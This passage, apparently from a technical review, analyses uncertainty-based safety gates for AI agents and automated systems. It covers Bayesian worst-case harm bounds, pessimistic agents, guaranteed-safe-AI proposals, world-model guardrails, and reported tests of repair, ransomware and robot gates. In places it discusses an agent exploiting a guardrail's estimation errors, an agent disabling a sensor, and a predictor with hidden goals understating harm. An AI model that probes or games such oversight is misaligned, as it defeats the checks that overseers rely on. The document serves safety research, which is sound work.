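The method avoids the norm by returning to an average over functions. The 90 per cent figure applies if the real pendulum behaves like a random draw from the sampling model, which the researchers chose, as they would a prior. It also applies to each trial separately, so the risk of breaking a limit at some point in a whole search could be much higher than 10 per cent. None of the 20 trials broke a limit, but 20 trials are too few to rule out a violation rate of 13 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

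## Allowing for several models that fit the data

Several models can fit the same data and still give different predictions for an action that nobody has tried. The usual Bayesian approach is to average their predictions. For example, averaging over two length scales gave the three-step cut an exceedance probability of 3.4 per cent, although one of the length scales alone gave 7.5 per cent. A more cautious gate uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible model predicts, which requires a rule for deciding which models are plausible.

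### How an average can hide a warning

Suppose the controller proposes a large cut in fan power, and three explanations fit its records. The cooling may be working normally, dust may have partly blocked the air filter, or the fan may stall at low power.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of passing 75 °C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cooling | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Blocked filter | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
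| Stalling fan | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The average exceedance probability is the sum of the products, about 3.5 per cent. A gate with a 5 per cent ceiling would allow the cut, even though the processor will very probably overheat if the stalling-fan theory is true.

If the posterior is right, a gate that minimises expected loss should use the probability of 3.5 per cent. But records of small cuts contain little evidence about stalling at low power, so the 2 per cent for that theory may come mostly from the prior. If a different prior had raised that 2 per cent to 10 per cent, the average would be 10.6 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent.

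*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gate that depends less on such weights. If a set of theories includes the correct one, most of the others can underestimate the harm, but the highest harm probability in the set is never lower than the correct one. This holds even if we don't know which theory is correct. Since a large set would include some absurd theories, the gate also has to consider how well each theory fits the data.

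### A bound for independent records

If the records are independent draws from one distribution, the gate can select the theory for which the posterior probability multiplied by the probability of harm is largest. In the example, that is the stalling-fan theory, which gives a bound of 90 per cent.

The proof is short. Let p\* and h\* be the posterior and harm probability of the true theory, and let p and h be those of the theory the gate picks. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

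p\*h ≥ ph ≥ p\*h\*,

and dividing by p\* gives h ≥ h\*. The true harm probability is therefore no higher than the bound.

With enough independent records, the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior, provided that its prior is above zero and no other theory makes exactly the same predictions. But the builder can't tell from this result when that has happened. Suppose the fan does stall, but the theory that it stalls has a posterior of 1.7 per cent instead of 2. Its product then falls below that of the blocked filter, so the gate reports a bound of 20 per cent when the true probability is 90 per cent.

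The number of records needed to distinguish the theories depends on how much their predictions differ. If two theories predict peaks 1 °C apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C, it takes about 14 records on average to overcome a prior that favours the wrong theory by a thousand to one. If the predictions are only 0.1 °C apart, it takes about 1,400. If the theories make the same predictions for every cut in the records and different ones only for deeper cuts, more records of the same kind will never distinguish them.

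### A bound for dependent records

A controller's records are rarely independent, because it chooses each action in light of earlier outcomes. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable theories. The share is 0.08/0.98, or 8.2 per cent, for the blocked filter and 2 per cent for the stalling fan. The most probable theory always qualifies. The cautious bound is the highest harm probability among the plausible theories:

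| α | Plausible theories | Cautious bound | Chance that the guarantee fails, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Normal cooling | 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.05 | Normal cooling, blocked filter | 20% | 15% |
| 0.01 | All three | 90% | 3% |

The last column assumes the three theories started out equally likely. It follows from the main result: if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the plausible set. When it does, the bound holds at every time and for every action, including one a planner picked from thousands of candidates.

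At α = 0.1, the "cautious" bound is far below the average of 3.5 per cent, because the gate excludes both theories that predict trouble. A builder who chooses α for convenience can therefore make the gate more permissive than plain averaging would. Using the larger of the bound and the average would prevent this.

#### Why the true theory rarely drops out

The guarantee relies on the fact that, on average, the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability does not rise as records arrive. Suppose the true theory and its only rival each have a posterior of 50 per cent, so the inverse is 2. A hot peak has a 20 per cent chance under the true theory and a 60 per cent chance under the rival. A hot peak would lower the true theory's posterior to 25 per cent, for an inverse of 4. A cooler peak would raise it to 67 per cent, for an inverse of 1.5. Weighted by the true theory's probabilities,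 the average inverse is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as before.

If a positive quantity does not rise on average, the chance that it ever grows to twenty times its starting value is at most one in twenty. The inverse of the true theory's posterior probability is such a quantity. So if the true theory has a prior of one third, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that its posterior ever drops below a twentieth of that, or about 1.7 per cent.

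Bengio and colleagues also derive a simpler bound, which divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory. With δ at 5 per cent and equal priors, this bound is 0.018/0.0167, or 108 per cent, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100 per cent.

#### Dividing a theory into variants

The plausible set depends on how finely the builder divides the theories. Suppose the builder splits the stalling-fan theory into ten variants, each with a different stalling point and a posterior of 0.2 per cent. At α = 0.01, none is plausible, and the bound falls from 90 to 20 per cent. The guarantee remains valid only if the builder also reduces α, because each variant has a tenth of the original prior.

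The same problem affects a Gaussian process with many candidate length scales. On a fine grid, every length scale has a low posterior probability, so α must be small too.

### Why the true theory needs prior weight

Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the data under that theory, so a theory with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero. If nobody thought of the theory that the fan stalls, it cannot enter the plausible set, however small α is. The bound in the example would then be at most 20 per cent.

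Bengio and colleagues use the example of a fair coin with a prior that allows only two biased ones. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 70 per cent and the other gives it 30 per cent. The posterior favours the first by about 30 to one when there have been four more heads than tails, and the second by the same ratio when there have been four more tails than heads. It never settles, and from time to time it gives almost all the probability to a false theory.

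More commonly, the posterior concentrates on the available theory that comes closest to the truth in predicting the recorded data. But the theory that predicts best at ordinary fan settings may be wrong about a deep cut.

This requirement, like the limit on the function norm in the bounds for Gaussian processes, makes the guarantee depend on a number that the builder cannot check. A very broad set of theories is more likely to include the truth but leaves less prior probability for each theory.

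### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game with ten options, known as *arms*. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each present or absent, and its average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The program starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and learns from the rewards.

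If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms that give the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the gate rejects every arm.

Bengio and colleagues compared four gates over 10,000 episodes. Each gate rejected an arm if the arm's estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeded a ceiling. The first gate used the bound for independent records, although the records were dependent. The second used the plausible set with various values of α, and the third used the plain posterior average. The fourth used the true probability, which a real gate would not have.

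- With low α, the gate rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent.
- With middling α, it performed about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.
- The gate for independent records was about as conservative as the one with low α.

Even the cheating gate had many explosions when the ceiling was 10 per cent. If every step carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93 per cent.

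The experiment does not show that the plausible set is better than averaging. However, the conditions favored averaging, because the program drew the hidden lists from the same distribution that the gates used as their prior. The plausible set should be more useful when the prior is wrong, which this experiment did not test.

It also shows that the guarantee covers little in practice, because with 1,024 equally likely lists it applies only when α is below about 0.001. In a separate test without gates, the bound was at least as high as the true probability much more often than the theory required, but this was due to the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 50 per cent, a large α usually gave too low an estimate.

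### An agent that assumes the worst

Taking the worst case over plausible models is an older idea, which Cohen and Hutter (2020) applied in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* to an agent that chooses its own actions. The agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest. In the cooling example, it would consider normal cooling and a blocked filter at β = 0.95, and all three theories at β = 0.99. If the stalling-fan theory were split into ten equally probable variants, the agent would still need to include six of them to exceed β = 0.99.

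The agent also lets a *mentor*, such as a person, choose the next action when the mentor seems likely to achieve much more than the pessimistic plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event, even if its designers did not think of that event. For example, one of the agent's models matches the real world until the processor is destroyed, then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the processor has never been destroyed, this model fits the data as well as the true model does. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, so any plan that destroys the processor has a worst-case value of zero.

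The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior of the "zero reward" model divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 95 per cent guarantee needs a β of 0.99995.

The argument also applies to harmless events. The first three-step cut is unprecedented too, so a very pessimistic agent may leave it to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. Their proof also doesn't rule out the mentor causing a disaster. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal because the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

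### Obstacles to a working gate

Bengio and colleagues list similar problems for their proposal. The most obvious is overcaution, because some theory that fits the data may predict harm from almost any new action. The theory that the fan stalls could block the deep cut indefinitely, since only a deep cut would test it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions. For the fan, a trial on spare equipment would show whether the deep cut is safe.

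Computation is another difficulty. The bandit experiment could check all 1,024 hidden lists, but 40 features would allow about a trillion. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, which does most of the computation before the gate has to decide. The gate must also search for the cautious theory, which is harder than averaging. A program that samples 100 theories from the posterior has a 13 per cent chance of never drawing one with a posterior of 2 per cent. Missing that theory would hardly affect an average, but it could lower the maximum from 90 to 20 per cent.

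In the fan example, harm means a peak above 75 °C. For an agent that manages files, the builder might write a less exact rule, such as "do not delete anything important", which can be read in several ways. Bengio and colleagues would treat each reading as part of a theory, so a plausible strict reading could block an action even if a lenient one is more probable. They do not say how to turn such a sentence into something that has a probability.

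An agent may also learn where the estimates are wrong. The bound holds for every action only if the posterior is exact, and a neural network will approximate it. An agent that compares many actions may therefore pick one whose danger the network underestimates, as with the optimizer's curse.

Tampering with the sensor is a special case. Suppose that in one theory harm occurs when the processor overheats, and in another it occurs when the sensor records overheating. The two theories make the same predictions while the sensor works, so no data from that time can separate them. With a small enough α, both remain plausible, and the gate can block an action that would disable the sensor and let the processor overheat. If the sensor has already failed, its readings will fit the second theory better, even though that theory is wrong.

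### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider programme that includes this proposal. The programme has three parts: a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves or bounds how reliably the system meets the specification. For the fan, these could be a model of the processor's temperature, the 75 °C limit, and a calculation of the highest probability of exceeding that limit.

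The world model can be anything from a trained black-box simulator to a model formally verified against the laws of physics. A learned distribution over theories lies between the two. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the possible behaviours without giving them probabilities and requiring the system to be safe under each. A fan controller could likewise assume that users may start any job at any time.

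Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world's complexity does not rule out modelling it, because a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be true, but the people checking the AI might not have such a model.

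Even when the uncertainty is stated, the safety guarantee can also be weak. If a model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, their formula guarantees that a plan that is safe under the model will actually be safe with a probability of 90 per cent over 100 steps, but only 37 per cent over 1,000.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Using several theories loosens the requirement to match the world, since only one of them has to be right, but does not remove it.

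A test of models written by AI supports the objection. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal world models, three times per game. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a check for internal consistency, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference model over the first three moves. The most common error was adding structure that the reference did not have. Some mismatches may be harmless, because two models can describe the same game in different detail, but a verifier could still produce a valid proof from a model that is consistent but describes the wrong game.

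### Guardrails based on world models

Recent guardrails for AI agents use simpler versions of these ideas. *DreamGuard* (2026) trains a world model on the history of a task and the proposed action. The model predicts the next state and scores the immediate danger and the risk accumulated over earlier steps. The guardrail then allows the action, holds it for a more cautious response, or blocks it. *CORA* (2026), which checks agents that operate mobile phone apps, gives each action a single risk score and sets the threshold by conformal risk control. If the score exceeds the threshold, another model's output determines whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. Neither method, as described, takes the worst case over several plausible theories.

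*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) judges an action by whether the agent can still avoid failure afterward. As in predictive control, a state counts as safe only if some policy would keep the agent out of failure from then on. When the agent cannot tell which of several states it is in, the method requires that none of them be a failure, which means taking the worst case over states instead of theories.

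Bengio is also scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing a system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's central part, a Predictor trained to estimate the posterior probability of statements about the world. A guardrail blocks an action if the predicted odds of harm are too much higher with the action than without it. In the earlier example of a failed cooling pump, the guardrail would let the controller move jobs to another machine, because the move reduces the odds of overheating to about a seventh of what they would otherwise be.

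The Predictor's estimate is a posterior probability, so it averages over theories, as the 3.5 per cent in the cooling example does. *Safety from Honesty* addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that has hidden goals and understates harm. Its main result is that the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training, and the second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions.

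The argument covers neither honest mistakes due to missing data nor inputs designed to mislead the Predictor. It therefore does not address the possibility that nobody thought of the correct theory, or that an agent searches for the guardrail's errors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes plans to use the system to monitor other companies' models and block harmful actions. LawZero's research page describes guardrails as an expected use but lists no test of one.

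## Reported tests of gated automated systems

Several research groups have tested complete gates on faults injected into software, on recorded attacks, or on a robot with deliberately corrupted sensor data. They generally report fewer mistakes with a gate than without one. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from estimating uncertainty, because most of these gates also pass many cases to people.

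### Three limits on software repairs

Dai and colleagues built a system that repairs software faults. It rejects any candidate repair that exceeds a limit on how widely its effects would spread, how hard it would be to undo, or how much five models differ in their predictions of its outcome.

The program estimates the spread of effects from a map of which services depend on which, and reversibility from records of past attempts to undo repairs. For the disagreement, it trains five models on different random resamples of the records. Each model predicts three probabilities: that the repair will resolve the fault, that it will resolve it only partly, and that it will be a *false repair*, one that fails or makes things worse. The disagreement is the average distance between each model's three probabilities and the ensemble mean:

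u = (1/5) Σ ‖fₘ − f̄‖

If three models predict 80, 10 and 10 per cent and the other two predict 30, 10 and 60 per cent, the mean is 60, 10 and 30 per cent and u is 0.34. If all five predict a 70 per cent chance of a false repair, u is zero, so this limit alone would not stop the repair.

The program then ranks the remaining repairs partly by their predicted chance of success, which it estimates from the eight most similar past incidents. It carries out the best repair if the repair's score is higher than the estimated benefit of asking an engineer, which depends on how busy the engineers are and how critical the service is, among other things. If no repair is within the limits, the program asks an engineer or waits for more evidence.

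In one example, a network failure cut off the payment service. The standard repair was a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The program rejected the restart because its irreversibility score was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55 for that situation. It drained the service's connections instead, and the fault was gone in 52 seconds.

#### Results and their limits

Dai and colleagues injected 1,664 faults of 11 kinds, such as overloaded processors and lost network packets, and collected 8,320 decision records. They ran each repair in an isolated copy of the application and reset the copy afterwards. They kept 15 per cent of the data for testing. The main baseline was a *runbook*, a fixed list with one repair for each kind of fault. In the table, "resolved" includes faults that engineers fixed after the system escalated them.

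| Method | Resolved | False repairs | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| No risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |

The full system's false-repair rate was 39 per cent lower than the runbook's, but the system escalated more than a third of its decisions, while the runbook escalated none. The paper does not state whether the rate is a share of all decisions or only of the repairs that the system carried out. If it is a share of all decisions, about 17.6 per cent of the decisions that the system did not escalate ended in a false repair, only slightly below the runbook's 18.3 per cent. If it is a share of the repairs carried out, the full 39 per cent reduction applies to those repairs.

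For a fairer comparison, Dai and colleagues adjusted several methods to escalate about 34 per cent of decisions. The full system's false-repair rate was then 11.4 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent for the best alternative, a learned policy with a single limit on false repairs, and 14.1 per cent for the version with a fixed escalation threshold. The full system's advantage therefore does not come only from escalating more. This comparison did not include the runbook.

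Removing the risk filter nearly doubled the false-repair rate, but it also cut escalation from 36.5 to 3.8 per cent, so the result mixes two effects. The version with one combined risk score has the same problem. No version left out only the disagreement between the five models, so the study does not show whether they were worth training.

The rate of false repairs in the test also exceeded the budget of 10 per cent that Dai and colleagues had set in training. With a budget of 5 per cent the rate was 7.8 per cent, and with a budget of 20 per cent it was 16.2 per cent. Their theoretical bound allows some overshoot because it adds two error terms to the budget. It also assumes that the records cover the situations and repairs that will come up in use, which is similar to the overlap assumption in causal estimation. Dai and colleagues call this assumption unverifiable in practice and do not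 claim a formal guarantee.

The gate escalates fewer decisions when engineers are busy. At a load of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, it escalated 2.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 7.2 per cent for the fixed threshold. This avoids long queues, but the paper does not report a false-repair rate for busy periods, when the system handles nearly all decisions itself.

Every injected fault had one known cause in one service, and the "past decisions" in the training data came from a program that imitated imperfect engineers. When Dai and colleagues gave the system a random diagnosis in 30 per cent of test incidents, its false-repair rate rose to 15.1 per cent. They say that disagreement rises sharply for new kinds of fault and leads to escalation, but they report no test on kinds of fault missing from the training data.

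### A repair gate without model uncertainty

GuardedAct, which Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe, also repairs software faults. A language model proposes repairs of five types, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier configuration. The program tries each one in a *sandbox*, a simplified copy of the system that replays recent measurements. It then calculates the expected damage, B, by adding up, over all services within three steps of the target, the service's share of traffic multiplied by the fraction of the simulated minute for which it ran badly. The gate combines B with a fixed score for how easily a repair of that type can be undone, r:

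score = 1 − (B / B_max)(1 − r),

where B_max is the largest damage among the candidates for the same incident. The program carries out the repair if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

This formula does not account for model uncertainty. Cai and colleagues call the fraction of time a probability, but it comes from a simulation and does not measure how wrong that simulation may be. If the sandbox leaves out a dependency between two services, the predicted damage is too low and the score is too high.

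The formula has two further weaknesses. Restoring a configuration has an r of 0.90, so it scores at least 0.90 and always passes the gate, even when it is the most damaging candidate. The score also measures damage only relative to the worst candidate's. A restart, with an r of 0.10, scores 0.64 and passes if its predicted damage is 40 per cent of the worst candidate's. The score is the same whether the two damage figures are 0.04 and 0.1 or 4 and 10, although the restart would do a hundred times as much harm in the second case.

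Cai and colleagues tested the system on a social-network application with 30 software components, injecting five kinds of fault 100 times each. "Recovered" means that the application was healthy again within five minutes, and "damage" is the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair:

| Method | Recovered | Damage | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, any repair | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
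| Fixed list of repairs | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model, five types of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Limiting the language model to five types of repair accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage, before any sandbox or gate was added. The sandbox added about eight seconds to each repair.

The effect of the gate itself is less clear. With its threshold lowered from 0.6 to 0.3, the gate escalated only 5 per cent of repairs, and the recovery rate rose to 94 per cent. Yet removing the gate altogether reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. The paper does not explain why escalating the last 5 per cent of repairs should make such a difference.

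Cai and colleagues assume that an earlier step has found the right service to repair. If it has not, a repair that looks harmless in the sandbox can go ahead on the wrong service. A more accurate sandbox would not help with this problem, but estimating uncertainty about the diagnosis could.

### Two thresholds for ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment for their return. Kabuye, Issac and Neera (2026), in *Agentic SABRE*, present a system that decides whether to stop a suspicious program, ask an analyst or let it run. One neural network examines the program file and another examines how the program reads and writes data. Each makes 30 predictions with dropout, and the standard deviation of those predictions is its uncertainty. A third network combines the results into a single risk, p, and the gate uses the larger of the two uncertainties, σ:

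- *Contain* if p ≥ τ_high and σ ≤ κ_low.
- Otherwise, *escalate* if p ≥ τ or σ > κ.
- Otherwise, *allow*.

The system predicts whether the program is ransomware, not the consequences of stopping it, so stopping a harmless game would count the same as stopping a hospital's database.

The rules are meant to set a higher risk threshold for containing a program than for escalating it, but the published thresholds are reversed, at 0.99 for containment (τ_high) and 0.999999 for escalation (τ). The uncertainty limits are 0.229 for containment (κ_low) and 0.458 for escalation (κ). With these values, the gate can be less cautious about a very risky program when the uncertainty is greater. For example, it contains a program with a risk of 0.995 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If the uncertainty is 0.3 instead, the program is too uncertain to contain but not risky or uncertain enough to escalate, so the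 gate allows it.

The limit of 0.458 is also close to 0.5, the highest possible standard deviation for numbers between 0 and 1. Even if every prediction were exactly 0 or 1, at least 30 per cent would have to differ from the rest for the standard deviation to exceed the limit.

#### Results on recorded programs

On a collection of 138,047 program files, the combined network misclassified only one. The gate nevertheless escalated 72 per cent of the files and contained 1.5 per cent. These counts include the files used for training, so the near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence of how well the network would classify new programs.

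The behavioural data were much harder to classify. The gate escalated 93 per cent of about 750,000 cases. The combined network was right 94 per cent of the time, but one class made up 99.8 per cent of the cases, so always predicting that class would have been more accurate. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Unlike the repair study, Kabuye and colleagues tested the system without its uncertainty estimates. On the behavioural data, removing them increased missed ransomware from 43,656 to 58,441 cases and the escalation rate from 82 to 97 per cent. This suggests that the estimates contained useful information. But they were also inputs to the network that calculates the risk, so the test does not isolate their effect on the gate. The 82 per cent escalation rate also conflicts with the paper's own counts, which give 93 per cent for the same number of misses.

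The gate allowed only 39,496 programs, so at least 4,160 of the 43,656 missed cases must have gone to an analyst or been contained. A test of the gate would need to count the ransomware among the allowed programs.

Kabuye and colleagues also altered the recorded behaviour to imitate ransomware that tries to avoid detection. When the imitation ransomware encrypted files slowly, detection fell from 87.9 to 81.7 per cent and escalation rose from 8.8 to 10.2 per cent. When it hid its memory use, detection fell to 84.7 per cent without a rise in the network's average uncertainty, which fell slightly, and escalation stayed almost the same at 8.9 per cent.

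The system performed even worse on new families of ransomware. In a separate test on behavioural data, the AUC fell from 0.96 on a random split to 0.71 on families absent from training. The paper reports that the gate escalated these unfamiliar cases, but not how many. The file and behaviour collections share no programs, so no test gave the system both kinds of evidence from the same program.

### Handing control of a flying robot to its operator

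SPIRIT, the flying robot arm that Lee and colleagues built, uses a Gaussian process to decide how much control a person has. A neural network estimates where a pipe or valve is and how it is turned, and the Gaussian process estimates the uncertainty of those six numbers. The force on the arm is

F = αF_h + (1 − α)F_a,

where F_h comes from the operator and F_a from the robot's automatic guidance. If the sum of the six variances is below a threshold, α is one half and the guidance helps to steer the arm towards the target. Above the threshold, α is 1 and the operator has full control. Operators can also change the setting with a foot pedal, and a headset shows them how confident the robot's perception is.

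The gate concerns the robot's present surroundings, and no model predicts whether the grasp will succeed. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at the upper end of the uncertainty observed in normal conditions. The gate therefore detects unusual scans, but its threshold is not based on an estimate of how large an error would be dangerous. Adding the variances also mixes distances with angles. If distances were in millimetres instead of metres, their variances would be a million times as large and would dominate the sum.

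#### The user study

Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control used the robot to grasp a valve that they could not see directly. When perception worked, all 15 succeeded with SPIRIT, in 62 seconds on average. With only a video image and no guidance, 13 succeeded, and the average time was 160 seconds. A gate that switched off SPIRIT's guidance too readily would lose much of this benefit.

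In a second set of trials, the researchers made the perception system fail. All 15 participants still succeeded with SPIRIT, in 78 seconds on average. When the guidance stayed on despite the failure, only six succeeded.

The comparison used a different fault for each system. For SPIRIT, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the scans, and the rise in uncertainty switched the guidance off. For the system without uncertainty, they shook the guidance back and forth by 10 centimetres ten times a second, because real errors could have broken the robot. They argue that a real failure could have been worse, but it could also have been less disruptive, so the success rate of 40 per cent depends on the fault they chose.

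The added noise far exceeded what such sensors normally produce, which probably made it easy to detect. A clean scan that the network matches to the wrong pipe would be a harder case. With 15 successes in 15 attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Lee and colleagues repeated the failures during demonstrations on a mock-up of an industrial site, without warning the operator. The guidance switched off until perception recovered, and the operator completed both tasks, moving a heavy object and closing a valve. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on a person who can finish the job by remote control, and that they have not yet tested it on failures that arise naturally or outdoors.

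### When to run the full simulation

A gate can also pass a decision to a slower and more reliable program. Engineers often need thousands of simulations to estimate how often a design will exceed a limit, and each simulation may take hours. They can replace most of these simulations with a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model fitted to a few full simulations. *MOOSE ProbML* (Dhulipala, German and Che, 2025) describes tools for machine learning and uncertainty in energy research that are part of MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating physical systems. One of these tools, *ActiveLearningGPDecision*, uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate and checks each prediction before accepting it. If the check fails, the tool runs the full simulation, adds the result to the records and refits the Gaussian process.

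The check can use the *U function*, which *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) traces to a method published in 2011:

U(x) = |μ(x) − limit| / σ(x).

In the documentation's example, a prediction needs a U of at least 2. For a normal distribution, this means the surrogate has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of putting the result on the wrong side of the limit.

In the cooling controller, the rule would accept the prediction of 90 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, because U is 30. A full simulation would only confirm that the processor will overheat. For the original three-step cut, with a mean of 64.2 °C and a standard deviation of 7.4 °C, U is only 1.5, so the program would run the simulation.

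MOOSE also offers a check that ignores the limit and uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. By this measure, the prediction of 50 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C is much less reliable than the prediction of 90 °C, although each is clearly on one side of the limit. The result also depends on the temperature scale, because the same standard deviation is 10 per cent of the mean in degrees Celsius but 1.5 per cent in kelvins.

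The documentation's example has three uncertain inputs, including the material's conductivity and the heat supplied to it. The program first fits the Gaussian process after six full simulations, then checks whether each new input needs another full simulation. The documentation explains how to set this up but reports no test of how many simulations the rule saves or how often it accepts a wrong prediction.

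The program never checks the predictions it accepts, so an error caused by too long a length scale can persist. An engineer could run the full simulation on a random sample of accepted inputs, which is much easier than releasing blocked actions on real equipment. This would compare the surrogate only with the simulation, which may differ from the real system.

### Events, baselines and the value of asking

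None of the tests used incidents from a system that customers or businesses depended on. The robot study came closest because it used real hardware and people, but its failures were artificial.

| System | What the model predicts | Uncertainty in the gate | Test | Comparison most relevant to the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Effects of a repair | Disagreement of five models | Injected faults | Other methods with equal escalation |
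| Cai and colleagues | Damage from a repair | None | Injected faults | Same five types of repair, without checks |
| Kabuye and colleagues | Whether a program is ransomware | Spread of dropout predictions | Recorded programs | Same system without uncertainty |
| Lee and colleagues | Position of an object | Gaussian process variance | Corrupted scans on a real robot | Guidance that stays on |
| MOOSE | Result of a simulation | Gaussian process standard deviation | None reported | None reported |

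Neither repair study included the useful baseline of escalating the same share of cases at random. Piatrashyn and colleagues did include one, passing random steps to a larger language model. The published figures allow a rough estimate for the repair system. If the runbook had passed a random 36.5 per cent of its cases to engineers who made no false repairs, its false-repair rate over all decisions would have fallen from 18.3 to 11.6 per cent. This is almost the same as the full system's 11.2 per cent, if that figure also covers all decisions.

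GuardedAct does better on this test. If a random 35 per cent of the language model's restricted repairs had been referred to people who did no damage, damage would have fallen from 14.2 to about 9.2 per cent. With GuardedAct it fell to 5.2 per cent, so the checks probably referred the more harmful repairs, even without an estimate of model uncertainty.

Both estimates assume perfect engineers, and neither repair study describes who answered the escalated cases or how long the answers took. GuardedAct's average recovery time was 61 seconds, although it escalated more than a third of its repairs. A fault that waited ten minutes for an engineer's answer would not count as recovered, because the study's limit was five minutes.
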